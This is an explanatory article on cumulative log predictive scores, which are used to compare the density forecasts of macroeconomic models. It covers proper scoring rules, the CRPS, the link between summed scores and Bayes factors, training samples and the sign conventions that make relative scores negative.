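# Cumulative log predictive scores: comparing the density forecasts of macroeconomic models and reading negative relative scores

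## How does the log score grade a density forecast?

The log predictive score is a grade for forecasts that are probability distributions. Macroeconomists use it to compare models of growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Before each quarter, every model assigns a probability density to each value the variable might take. Once the statistical office publishes the actual value, the model's score for the quarter is the natural logarithm of the density it assigned to that value. The running sum of these scores is the cumulative log predictive score. Subtracting one model's sum from another's gives a curve that shows which model leads, by how much, and when the lead arose.

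### Density forecasts

Most published economic forecasts are a single number, such as growth of 2 percent next year. A density forecast, or predictive density, spreads probability over all the values a variable might take, so readers can calculate the chance of a recession or of inflation above some threshold. Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022) write in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* that a density contains much more information than an interval, and an interval more than a point.

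The best-known example is the Bank of England's fan chart. The Bank has published its inflation forecast as a probability distribution since February 1996, as Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained in *The Inflation Report projections* (1998). The chart shows past inflation as a line that opens at the present date into shaded bands, darkest in the middle. The bands widen over time because the more distant future is harder to forecast. A vertical slice through the fan at any date is a density forecast for that date. *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Clark, 2009) lists the central banks of Canada, Norway, South Africa and Sweden among the others that routinely published such charts.

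The fan chart has since lost some of its standing. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair who reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024, said the charts had weak conceptual foundations and "should be eliminated", according to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. In a June 2026 speech, *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, praised the chart for acknowledging uncertainty and blamed its poor reputation mainly on the forecasts that went into it. That argument is largely about how to talk to the public, but data can settle the separate question of whether the probabilities were any good. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested the fans in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* and found those for inflation fairly well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the outcomes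 occurred. The fans for GDP growth were less well calibrated.

### The models

The simplest model in common use is the autoregression (AR), which predicts a variable from its own recent past. An AR might model growth as the sum of a constant, fractions of the last two quarters' growth, and a random shock. It is crude, but since the mid-1980s its point forecasts have often been more accurate than those of larger models, so it is a natural benchmark.

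A vector autoregression (VAR) does the same for several variables at once, and each equation includes past values of every variable. The number of coefficients grows fast, and a VAR with four variables and four lags already has 68, including the constants. Forecasters therefore usually estimate VARs by Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief (typically that each variable depends mostly on its own past) and update it with the data.

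Adding stochastic volatility to either of these lets the size of the typical shock drift over time. In Clark's version, the logarithm of each shock variance follows a random walk, so the forecast distribution widens after a run of large surprises and narrows again when surprises become smaller.

The equations of a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model come from theoretical assumptions about how households, firms and policymakers behave, and data help estimate the parameters. The Bank of England's main forecasting model, COMPASS, is a DSGE model. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compared the Bank's own forecasts with benchmarks from an AR, a Bayesian VAR and a mechanical run of COMPASS.

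Any of these models can produce a density forecast. Its spread comes from future shocks and uncertainty about the coefficients. Researchers usually approximate the density by simulating thousands of possible futures, and the simulation can add errors of its own.

### The out-of-sample exercise

A model with enough coefficients can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. The standard remedy is to replay history, letting the model see only what came before each forecast. Clark's study is a good specimen, and its steps are typical:

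1. Set aside an early stretch of data as a training sample. Clark's data began in 1961, and the evaluation period ran from the first quarter of 1985 to the third quarter of 2008.
2. Estimate each model on the data up to the forecast date.
3. Have each model issue its density for the coming quarter, and for longer horizons if those are of interest.
4. Compare the density with the value that actually occurred, and record the score.
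5. Add a quarter of data, estimate everything again, and repeat. In Clark's case that meant 95 rounds.

In step 5, researchers have to decide how much old data to keep. An expanding (or recursive) sample keeps the same start date and grows by one quarter each round. A rolling sample has a fixed length, 80 quarters in Clark's study, and drops the oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one. Longer samples give more precise estimates of the coefficients, but they can combine very different periods. In Clark's example, a model with constant variances estimated on data from 1960 to 2006 would probably have given far too wide a distribution for growth in 2007, because its sample included the volatile 1970s. The same kind of model estimated on data from 1985 to 2008 would probably have given too narrow a distribution for 2009.

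Statistical offices revise GDP for years after the first release, so a model that uses today's figures for 1985 draws on information that nobody had in 1985. Careful studies instead use real-time vintages, snapshots of the data as they stood at each date. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps an archive of them for the United States. In a typical mid-quarter vintage, the national accounts stop at the previous quarter, so a forecast described as one quarter ahead often covers the current quarter.

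Revisions also make it unclear which published figure should count as the outcome. Clark used the second estimate, because a forecaster in 1985 could not have foreseen later changes in how statisticians define output. The Bank of England prefers the figure published three years later, where it exists, which it considers a more definitive picture of the economy. Its GDP forecasts look worse against those mature figures than against first releases. Either choice is reasonable, but a comparison between models must at least score them all against the same outcomes.

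### The formula

The scoring rule itself is old. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a paper that appeared in its journal version in 2007, credit it to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1952. If p is the forecast density and y the value that occurred, the score is

log score = ln p(y).

Diebold and colleagues describe the log score as a preference for "small surprises". Many authors, including Clark and Diebold, put a minus sign in front of the score, so lower is better in their tables. Below, as in Gneiting and Raftery, higher is better.

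For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ the score has three parts:

log score = −½ ln(2π) − ln σ − ½ ((y − μ)/σ)².

The first term is about −0.92 for every normal forecast. The term −ln σ penalises width, so doubling the standard deviation lowers it by ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the outcome. The last term penalises the distance between the outcome and the forecast's centre, measured in the forecast's own standard deviations.

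A larger σ raises the penalty for width and lowers the penalty for missing the outcome. Over many quarters, the average score is highest when σ² equals the average squared miss. Real models often get the width wrong. Clark checked forecast intervals meant to contain the outcome 70 percent of the time. One-quarter-ahead intervals from a Bayesian VAR with constant variances and a rolling sample contained it 74 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the variable, so they were mostly too wide. With stochastic volatility, the range was 71 to 79 percent.

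Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. A normal inflation forecast with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a density of about 2 at its centre, so an outcome there gets a log score of about +0.69. The sign of one model's score therefore doesn't show whether the model forecasts well. The useful measure is the difference between two models' scores on the same outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose two forecasts of next quarter's annualized growth are both normal and centred on 2 percent. The narrow one has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the wide one has a standard deviation of 2.

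Suppose growth is 2.5. The narrow forecast misses by half of its standard deviation and scores −0.92 − 0 − 0.125 = −1.04. The wide forecast misses by a quarter of its standard deviation, but it loses 0.69 for its width and scores −0.92 − 0.69 − 0.03 = −1.64. The narrow forecast is ahead by 0.60, so it gave the outcome about 1.8 times as much density.

If growth instead comes in at −3, the narrow forecast misses by five standard deviations and the wide one by two and a half. The narrow forecast scores −0.92 − 0 − 12.5 = −13.42, and the wide one scores −0.92 − 0.69 − 3.125 = −4.74. The narrow forecast is behind by 8.68, which means the wide one gave the outcome nearly 5,900 times as much density.

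The narrow forecast's log score exceeds the other's by 0.69 − 0.375 (y − 2)². The narrow forecast therefore scores higher whenever growth lies between about 0.64 and 3.36 percent. Its lead in a quarter can never exceed 0.69, but there is no limit to how far it can fall behind. The choice of data vintage can also matter. If a statistical office revises growth from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, the narrow forecast goes from 0.15 ahead to 0.27 behind, though neither forecast has changed.

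### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives them a lower expected score. The log score is strictly proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes that growth follows the density q but reports the density p. By her own lights, the report p will earn ∫ q(y) ln p(y) dy on average, while the honest report would earn ∫ q(y) ln q(y) dy. The cost of misreporting is the difference,

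∫ q(y) ln (q(y)/p(y)) dy,

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q. It cannot be negative. For any positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p/q gives

∫ q ln (p/q) dy ≤ ∫ q (p/q − 1) dy = ∫ p dy − ∫ q dy ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

and reversing the sign gives the result. The cost is zero only if p and q coincide.

In the example, if growth is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the wide forecast scores 0.32 lower per quarter than the narrow one on average. If the true standard deviation is 2, the narrow forecast scores 0.81 lower. With these two forecasts, then, overconfidence lowers the average score more than excessive caution does. Propriety holds only on average, not in every quarter. If growth turns out to be 2.5, the narrow forecast scores higher even if the wide one is exactly right.

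Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score, which grades a forecast by the density itself instead of its logarithm, is improper because it rewards forecasters for concentrating probability on the most likely value. A forecaster who believes the narrow distribution would score 0.28 on average by reporting it, and 0.40 by claiming a standard deviation of only 0.1. Under the log score, the honest report would average −1.42 and the false one about −48.6.

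The log score is one of many proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory from McCarthy, who described all the proper rules for a finite list of outcomes in 1956, through Hendrickson and Buehler, who extended the result to densities on the real line in 1971, to Gneiting and Raftery, who gave the general version. Under their theorem, the average score an honest forecaster expects to earn is a convex function of her beliefs for every proper rule, and any convex function of this kind yields a proper rule. For the log score, this function is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the expected loss in score from misreporting is the divergence above.

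### Locality, squared error and the CRPS

The log score depends on the forecast density only at the value that occurred, a property statisticians call locality. The probability that a model assigned to other values affects the score only by leaving less for the outcome.

Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to four ranges of growth: below 0, 0 to 2, 2 to 4, and above 4 percent. The first assigns 10, 40, 40 and 10 percent, and the second assigns 10, 40, 10 and 40 percent. Growth turns out to be 1 percent. Both gave that range 40 percent, so both score ln 0.4, or −0.92, although the second forecaster thought growth above 4 percent was just as likely as growth between 0 and 2 percent. Many people feel that the first forecast was better because it put more probability near the outcome.

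Researchers disagree about whether that feeling should count. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions deserve credit only for the probability they placed close to the truth. He also proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper local rule equals the log score multiplied by a constant, plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. Atmospheric scientists have tended to prefer rules that are sensitive to distance. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, regard the choice as ultimately subjective, which seems right.

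Locality also lets a forecaster get a high score without forecasting skill when the data can take only certain values, by putting tall, thin spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition.

The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which uses the cumulative distribution, the probability that the outcome falls at or below each value. The ideal cumulative distribution would jump from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS squares the difference between the forecast's curve and that jump, adds it up over all values, and puts a minus sign in front if higher scores are to be better. For a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error, and it is in the same units as the data. Like the log score, it is strictly proper for any forecast with a finite mean. The ranked score, its counterpart for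 ranges, gives the first forecaster −0.27 and the second −0.42 in the four-range example.

Squared error ignores the width of a forecast. The Bank of England's report evaluates central forecasts by the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss. By that measure the narrow and wide forecasts would tie in every quarter, because they share a centre. Squared error and the log score rank competing normal forecasts the same way when the forecasts all have the same fixed standard deviation, because then only their misses differ.

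Gneiting and Raftery give a closed formula for the CRPS of a normal forecast, so the three grades are easy to compare.

| Growth outcome | Grade (higher is better) | Narrow | Wide | Narrow minus wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Log score | −1.04 | −1.64 | +0.60 |
| 2.5 | CRPS | −0.33 | −0.52 | +0.19 |
| 2.5 | Minus squared error | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| −3 | Log score | −13.42 | −4.74 | −8.68 |
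| −3 | CRPS | −4.44 | −3.88 | −0.56 |
| −3 | Minus squared error | −25 | −25 | 0 |

The log score and the CRPS pick the same winner in both quarters, but the log score gives the bad quarter much more weight. Far from the centre of a normal forecast, the log score falls with the square of the forecast error, while the CRPS falls only in proportion to it. The narrow forecast would need about three quarters with an outcome of 2.5 to make up for its loss at −3 under the CRPS, compared with fifteen under the log score.

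## How are scores added up, and what does the sum measure?

When a Bayesian model forecasts one quarter ahead, its cumulative log score equals the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, which is the density the model assigned to the whole run of outcomes before any of them were observed. Bayesian statisticians use the marginal likelihood to choose between models. A sum of CRPS values has no comparable interpretation.

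### The chain rule

The probability of two events is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Densities obey the same rule, so the joint density of n quarters of data splits into n factors:

p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Each factor is a density for one quarter given all the quarters before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

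For a Bayesian model, these factors are its forecasts. Let θ stand for everything the model does not know, including hidden quantities such as past volatilities, and let p(θ) be the prior. The marginal likelihood of the first t quarters averages the density of the data over the prior:

mₜ = ∫ p(y₁, …, yₜ | θ) p(θ) dθ, with m₀ = 1.

After t − 1 quarters, Bayes' rule gives the model's updated belief about θ as p(θ) p(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ | θ) / mₜ₋₁. The forecast for quarter t averages the density of yₜ over that belief. Since mₜ₋₁ does not depend on θ, it comes outside the integral, and the remaining integral equals mₜ. The forecast density at the outcome is therefore mₜ / mₜ₋₁, and the log score is ln mₜ − ln mₜ₋₁. Adding up the scores over n quarters cancels every term except ln mₙ.

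We can check this with the two forecasts from the worked example. A model starts by giving each forecast a probability of one half. Growth is 2.5 percent in the first quarter and −3 percent in the second.

- In the first quarter the undecided model's density at 2.5 is the average of the narrow forecast's 0.352 and the wide one's 0.193, which is 0.273. It scores −1.30, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the narrow forecast to 65 percent.
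- In the second quarter the density at −3 is 0.0031, nearly all of it from the wide forecast's 35 percent share. The score is −5.77, and the sum is −7.07.
- Calculated in one go, the narrow forecast gave the pair of outcomes a density of about 0.0000005 and the wide one 0.0017. The average is 0.00085, and its logarithm is −7.07.

If the quarters had arrived in the opposite order, the scores would have been −5.43 and −1.64, with the same total. Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that when the order of the data carries no information, only the log score guarantees that a Bayesian model gets the same total in any order.

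### From a lead to posterior odds

Subtracting one model's sum from another's gives ln (m for model A / m for model B). The ratio inside the logarithm is the Bayes factor, so a cumulative relative score is a log Bayes factor. It becomes a statement about the models themselves once somebody says how plausible each was to begin with:

posterior odds = prior odds × e^lead.

In the example, the narrow forecast leads by 0.60 after the first quarter. With even prior odds, it is then 1.8 times as probable as the wide one. After the second quarter, its cumulative relative score is −8.08, and the odds are about 3,200 to 1 against it. An economist who started at 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow forecast would still end at about 320 to 1 against it.

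| Lead (log points) | Bayes factor | Probability of the leader, if it began at 50% | Probability of the leader, if it began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94% |

The arithmetic does not determine how large a lead must be to count as strong evidence. It also assumes that one of the models being compared is true.

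### Keeping the running total

A Bayes factor for a whole sample is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a model's advantage was steady or came from one extraordinary quarter. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) for judging statistical methods by their sequential forecasts, an approach he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". As his tutorial *Prequential Analysis* explains, it follows the same rule as the out-of-sample exercise, that no observation contributes to its own forecast. The approach doesn't require a Bayesian model, or any model, so a committee's hand-drawn densities can be scored the same way.

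Geweke's *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models* (1994) applied the decomposition in economics. An unusually low factor mₜ / mₜ₋₁ marks an observation that was improbable under the model. The ratio of two models' factors shows which observations account for a large Bayes factor. In the example, the −3 quarter contributed −8.68 to a total of −8.08, so the evidence against the narrow forecast comes entirely from that quarter.

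Forecasting papers plot this decomposition as a curve. *Inference on Self-Exciting Jumps in Prices and Volatility using High Frequency Measures* (2014) gives the usual reason, which is that the full-sample Bayes factor does not show how relative performance changed over the sample. In *Bayesian Model Comparison for Nonlinear State Space Models without Posterior Sampling*, Chan and Zhang (2026) compared seven volatility models on five-minute returns of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A model with two volatility factors, one lasting and one short-lived, had the highest marginal likelihood over the whole of 2025, but the monthly results varied. After the tariff episodes of April and October, the data most strongly favoured a model with sudden jumps in volatility, and from June to August they most strongly favoured the two-factor model.

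### Why the first observations do not count

The first forecast in the chain uses no data, so its score depends only on the prior. Even a prior that the researcher meant to be harmless can lower that score a lot.

Suppose a model says that growth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean, and growth in the first quarter is 2.5. If the prior for the mean is normal, centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the first score is −1.33. If the researcher instead uses a vague prior with a standard deviation of 100, the score is −5.52. Each further tenfold increase in the prior's standard deviation lowers the score by another 2.3 log points, without limit. Yet the two versions nearly agree after a single observation. If growth is 2.5 again, their second scores differ by only 0.12, and after a few years of data their forecasts are almost identical.

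As a prior gets vaguer, the model's posterior approaches a sensible limit, but its marginal likelihood goes to zero, so any rival with a fixed proper prior scores higher. Geweke calls this extreme case Lindley's paradox. Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of the terms in a marginal likelihood come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the available data. They suggest training the model on 10 or 50 percent of the data before scoring begins.

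That is the job of the training sample. If scoring starts after quarter s, the same cancellation gives

sum of log scores = ln mₙ − ln mₛ.

The sum of the log scores is the log density of the evaluation period given the training sample, which in effect has become part of the prior. Geweke also defended this approach on practical grounds. Economists usually look at all their data before they settle on a model, and even honest ones can tailor their choice to quirks in the data. He therefore wanted models compared on observations that arrived after the researcher had built them. Forecasting past data doesn't meet that standard. An economist who chooses a model in 2026 already knows about the financial crisis, even if the model's forecast for 2008 uses only data up to 2007.

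A training sample also reduces the sum's penalty for complexity. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation to the marginal likelihood, each parameter lowers a model's score by about ½ ln n log points over n observations. If scoring starts at quarter s, the reduction is only about ½ ln (n/s). For 1,000 observations that is 3.5 log points per parameter without a training sample, and 0.35 if the first 500 serve as one. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Multivariate Factor Stochastic Volatility Models* (2016) uses this split in an experiment on simulated returns driven by two common factors. Over the 500 scored days, models with too few factors did much worse, the score peaked at two, and adding more factors hardly lowered it. So a curve with a long training sample shows clearly when a model leaves something out, but only weakly when it includes too much.

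The curve starts at zero at the beginning of the evaluation period. *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Realized Volatility in Financial Asset Price Forecasting* (2026), for example, trains its models on data up to the end of 2009 and restarts the count at zero in 2010 in its charts for nine exchange-traded funds and the S&P index. Reading posterior odds directly from such a curve assumes that the models were equally plausible when scoring began. An economist who trusts the priors could instead carry over the odds from the training period.

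### Geweke and Amisano's comparison

Forecasters often cite Geweke and Amisano (2010), *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, for this method. They used two methods to judge the predictive distributions that five models produced for daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005.

First they compared the models by predictive likelihood, which is the log score method. Then they checked each model's forecasts against the outcomes using the probability integral transform, the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and show no pattern over time. If too many are near 0 and 1, the forecasts are too narrow.

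They mainly found that the two methods complement each other, since each exposed strengths and weaknesses that the other missed. In their companion paper, *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns*, one model did come out ahead on predictive likelihood. This was their own model, in which returns switch between hidden states, and it beat stochastic volatility models and models that tie today's volatility to recent surprises.

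The running example shows why a log score comparison needs the second check. Suppose growth is actually normal with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5, so neither forecast is right. The wide forecast gains about 0.15 log points a quarter on average, and its curve climbs steadily. But an interval to which it assigns a 70 percent chance of containing growth would contain it 83 percent of the time. The curve ranks the two forecasts correctly but doesn't show that the better one is badly calibrated.

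### When every model is wrong

Economists rarely believe that any of their models is literally true, and the sum still measures something in that case. Write D for the process that actually generates the data. If D is stable enough for long-run averages to settle down, Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, note that a model's average log score converges to its expected score under D. That expected score depends on how unpredictable D is, and on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between D and the model. Unpredictability lowers every model's score equally, so it drops out of the comparison:

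average lead of A over B → KL(D, B) − KL(D, A).

The average relative score therefore estimates how much closer one model is to the truth than the other. When the true standard deviation is 1.5, the narrow forecast's divergence is 0.22 and the wide one's is 0.07, which gives the 0.15 difference above. In real applications nobody knows the two divergences, so a lead of 0.15 a quarter could separate an excellent model from a good one or a poor model from a terrible one.

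After 40 quarters the wide forecast's expected lead is 6 log points, which gives posterior odds of about 400 to 1 in favour of a forecast that is wrong. Geweke and Amisano (2009) state the general result that, as data accumulate, the posterior probability of the model closest to the truth tends to one, even if that model is poor. A posterior probability of 99 percent is therefore conditional on the assumption that the list of models contains the truth. It is safer to read a cumulative score as Dawid does, as a record of how well each model forecast.

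### Forecasts several quarters ahead

Central banks care about inflation one or two years from now, so researchers also add up log scores for longer horizons. These sums are not the log of any joint density, because the chain rule uses each outcome's density given everything that came before it. A forecast made four quarters ahead doesn't use data from the three quarters just before the outcome. It also overlaps with the forecasts made just before and after it, so one shock can make several of them inaccurate.

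Suppose a model assumes that an interest rate changes each quarter by a normal shock with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The rate stays at 4 percent for four quarters, jumps to 7 in the fifth and remains there in the sixth. The two-quarter-ahead forecasts for the fifth and sixth quarters are both centred on 4 and miss by 3 points. Each scores −3.52, so the sum is −7.03. But the model implies that the two errors have a correlation of one half, because both include the fifth quarter's shock, so the log of their joint density is −5.39. Adding the scores treats the errors as independent, although the second largely repeats the first.

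Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024) write in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction* (Bayesian Analysis) that the usual average of multi-step log scores "has no direct Bayesian interpretation". They propose a replacement that has one. For each forecast date in the evaluation period, they multiply the Bayes factor from the k-step-ahead forecast made on that date by the ordinary one-step Bayes factor for all the data from the start of the period up to that date. The product is a ratio of genuine joint densities. Its logarithm, averaged over all the dates, measures how far the data have moved the posterior odds on average, and it splits into a part for k-step forecasting and a part for updating.

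They tested the measure on simulated data, where the true model is known. Each series had three variables, with 175 observations for training and 100 for evaluation, and the forecasts ran from one to eight steps ahead. In the first simulation, the shocks had constant variance. On the usual average, a model with unnecessary stochastic volatility scored slightly higher than the true model from five steps onwards. In the second simulation, volatility varied, and a model that specified it differently also scored higher than the true model on the usual average at four to six steps. The new measure ranked the true model first at every horizon in both simulations.

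This result is less impressive than it sounds. The false models' leads were at most 0.01 per forecast, which could easily be chance, and most of the difference between models in the new measure comes from the updating part. In the first simulation, a model that left out the long-run relationships between the variables trailed by 7.57 at eight steps, of which 7.02 came from updating. The updating part is made of one-step scores, and it counts the early ones many times because the first enters the product for every later date. The measure is a sound way to judge which model is most probable. Someone who wants the best forecasts two years ahead should still look at the two-year scores, as long as they don't convert the sum into odds.

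### One variable at a time

A VAR forecasts several variables jointly, while most published charts score them separately. The separate scores do not add up to the joint one. By the chain rule, the joint log score for growth g and unemployment u is

ln p(g, u) = ln p(g) + ln p(u | g),

whereas the single-variable score for unemployment is ln p(u), which ignores what growth turned out to be.

In this example, growth and unemployment are measured in standard deviations from their forecasts, and the model's forecast correlation between them is −0.8. If growth comes in two standard deviations low and unemployment two high, the single-variable scores are −2.92 each, or −5.84 together. The joint score is higher, at −3.55, because the model assigns more probability to the two moving in opposite directions. If both come in two standard deviations high, the single-variable scores are the same, but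 the joint score is −21.33.

A rival model with the same two single-variable forecasts but no correlation between the variables would tie with this model on both single-variable charts, whatever the outcome. On the joint score, it would be 2.3 log points behind in the first case and 15.5 ahead in the second. Only the joint score gives a Bayes factor for the whole models.

Single-variable scores are still useful to a reader who cares about one variable, and they help locate a joint model's weakness. The 2014 study of self-exciting jumps used them this way, scoring its models separately on stock returns and on a measure of volatility.

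### Plug-in forecasts and rolling samples

Many forecasters skip the averaging over θ. They estimate the parameters once per round and treat the estimates as exact. These plug-in forecasts are usually too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about the parameters. In the earlier example with an unknown mean, the plug-in forecast after one observation has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.41 for the Bayesian forecast with a very vague prior. The sum of plug-in log scores is neither a marginal likelihood nor the maximised log-likelihood. Geweke and Amisano (2009) note that it is lower than the maximised log-likelihood, which uses parameters chosen after seeing all the data.

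When a model is estimated on rolling samples, its summed log scores no longer equal its log marginal likelihood, even if every forecast is fully Bayesian. The equality holds because the denominator of each factor cancels the numerator of the one before. If the model drops its oldest quarter before each new forecast, the two terms are based on different data and don't cancel. *Optimal Prediction Pools* scored six models of S&P 500 returns on 7,324 days, using only the previous 1,250 trading days for each forecast. Three were plug-in models, and the three Bayesian ones also used rolling samples, so none of the six totals was a log marginal likelihood.

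The totals can still be compared, because any rule that turns past data into a density for the next observation implies a joint density for the whole series, which is the product of the one-step densities. If one rolling-sample forecaster leads another by 3 log points, the outcomes were still about 20 times as probable under the first forecaster's method as under the second's. These odds compare the methods, including the choice of window and estimator, and provide little evidence about the economic model inside them.

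Real-time data also weaken the link. A model is sometimes scored on figures that differ from the early releases it learned from, and the product of its forecast densities is then no longer the density of any single data set.

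## What does a negative relative score mean?

A negative relative score means that the benchmark gave the outcomes a higher density than the model did over all the scored quarters combined. A model can outscore the benchmark in ten quarters out of eleven and still have a negative total, and the total can be negative while the model is catching up. Many authors define the score with the opposite sign, so that a negative value favors the model.

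### Negative scores and negative relative scores

A single model's log score is negative whenever the density at the outcome is below 1. This is nearly always true for growth and inflation in annualized percent, because a normal forecast reaches a density of 1 only if its standard deviation is below 0.4. A model's running total therefore usually falls each quarter, even if the model is good. If growth is 2.5 percent in each of 20 quarters, the narrow forecast's total is −20.88 and the wide forecast's is −32.87. Both totals are negative, but with the wide forecast as the benchmark, the narrow one has a relative score of +11.99.

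The level of a single score also depends on the units. Annualized growth, as Clark measures it, is four times quarterly growth. Spreading the same forecast over a range four times as wide makes its density a quarter as high, so the log score falls by ln 4, or 1.39. In quarterly terms, the narrow forecast has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the outcome is 0.625, and the score is +0.34 instead of −1.04. The wide forecast scores −0.26 instead of −1.64, so the narrow forecast still leads by 0.60. Multiplying the data by c lowers every score by ln c, which does not change the difference between two models' scores.

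Daily financial data produce large positive totals for the same reason. Kastner (2016), in *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol*, scored three models of the euro's exchange rates with 22 currencies from December 2003 to April 2012. The model with stochastic volatility reached a total of 7,878 for the US dollar. The logarithm of an exchange rate usually moves by less than 0.01 in a day, so the densities are high, about 40 on a typical day here.

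The Danish krone's total in Kastner's table is only 1,473, while every other currency is above 7,500 with the same model, because the krone was scored in different units. Denmark pegs the krone closely to the euro, which made the usual units awkward for one of the estimation routines, so Kastner multiplied the krone's log price by 1,000. That lowered the score by 6.9 a day, or roughly 14,700 over the whole period. In the units of the other rows, the krone would have had the highest total in the table.

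Some tables contain both relative and absolute log scores. *Fast and Order-invariant Inference in Bayesian VARs with Non-Parametric Shocks* (Huber and Koop, 2023) compares VARs of three sizes on US data from 1977 to 2022. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, its table gives −0.188 for one of the large models and −1.489 for the benchmark. The −0.188 is a relative score, so that model forecast slightly worse than the benchmark. The −1.489 is the benchmark's own average log score, as the cell's shading indicates. A reader who overlooks the shading would conclude that the benchmark forecast much worse than the large model.

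Survey forecasts need one more adjustment because they give probabilities rather than densities. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues, 2023) describes how the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, when it began in 1999, asked for the probability that growth would fall in each of ten ranges, most of them half a percentage point wide. A probability can't exceed 1, so the log score of such a forecast is never positive. The probability of a half-point range is roughly half the density there, so scoring the survey on probabilities and a VAR on densities would give the VAR an advantage of about 0.69 log points every quarter, even if the two forecasts were identical. A fair comparison uses the probabilities that both forecasts assigned to the same ranges.

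### Sign conventions

In this report, a relative score is the model's log score minus the benchmark's, so positive is better. Much of the literature uses the same convention. Huber and Koop write that positive numbers in their chart indicate gains from the feature they added to the model, and that negative numbers suggest it "hurts predictive performance". Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025) also subtract the benchmark's cumulative log score from the model's in their study of exchange-rate forecasts, *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, and interpret positive numbers as the model outperforming the benchmark.

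Other authors reverse the sign. In Clark's tables "a lower score implies a better model", so the VAR with stochastic volatility, which averaged 7.345 one quarter ahead, beat the version without it, which averaged 8.526. Ardia, Boudt and Catania (2016), in *Generalized Autoregressive Score Models in R*, also use a negative log score. Their package prints an average of −2.389 for the returns on one share, which is a log score of +2.389. The printed value is negative only because the returns are in decimals. In percent, the same forecasts would average about +2.2 on the package's scale.

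Under this convention, the sign of the difference from a benchmark also flips. Ardia and colleagues compared their model with GARCH, a standard model in which today's volatility depends on recent surprises. For a joint forecast of three share returns, they report a test statistic of −4.15, which favours their model.

The CRPS usually appears as a ratio. In the charts of Chernis and colleagues, a ratio below one means that the model outperformed the benchmark, and a ratio above one means that it did worse. The CRPS is in the units of the data, so rescaling the data multiplies both models' scores by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Log scores are compared by their difference instead because rescaling adds the same constant to each, which would change their ratio.

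A single paper often uses several sign conventions. In the charts of *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026), a model beats the benchmark if its value is "below zero for CSFE or above zero for CLPL". CSFE is the cumulative squared forecast error, and CLPL is the cumulative log predictive likelihood, another name for the cumulative log score.

| Study | Number | The model beats the benchmark if the number is |
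|---|---|---|
| Huber and Koop | Difference in log scores | above 0 |
| Huber and Koop | Ratio of mean squared errors | below 1 |
| Fan and colleagues | Difference in cumulative log scores | above 0 |
| Clark | Average log score with the sign reversed | below the benchmark's |
| Ardia and colleagues | Test statistic for the difference in negative log scores | below 0 |
| Chernis and colleagues | Ratio of CRPS values | below 1 |

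A reader who confuses the conventions for squared-error ratios and log score differences can miss a disagreement between the two measures. For one medium-sized VAR, Huber and Koop report a squared-error ratio of 0.872 for GDP growth, with a log score difference of −0.023 in brackets underneath. The ratio is below one, so the model's point forecasts were clearly better than the benchmark's, but the difference is below zero, so its density forecasts were slightly worse.

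To find out which convention a paper uses:

1. Look up the definition of the score. A minus sign in front of the logarithm, or a phrase such as "negative log score" or "loss", means that lower is better.
2. Find out whether the authors subtract or divide, and in which order. The line that marks a tie is at zero for a difference and at one for a ratio.
3. Read the note under the chart or table, which often gives the direction in words.
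4. Check the result against a comparison whose winner you already know, such as the model that the authors call the best in their text.

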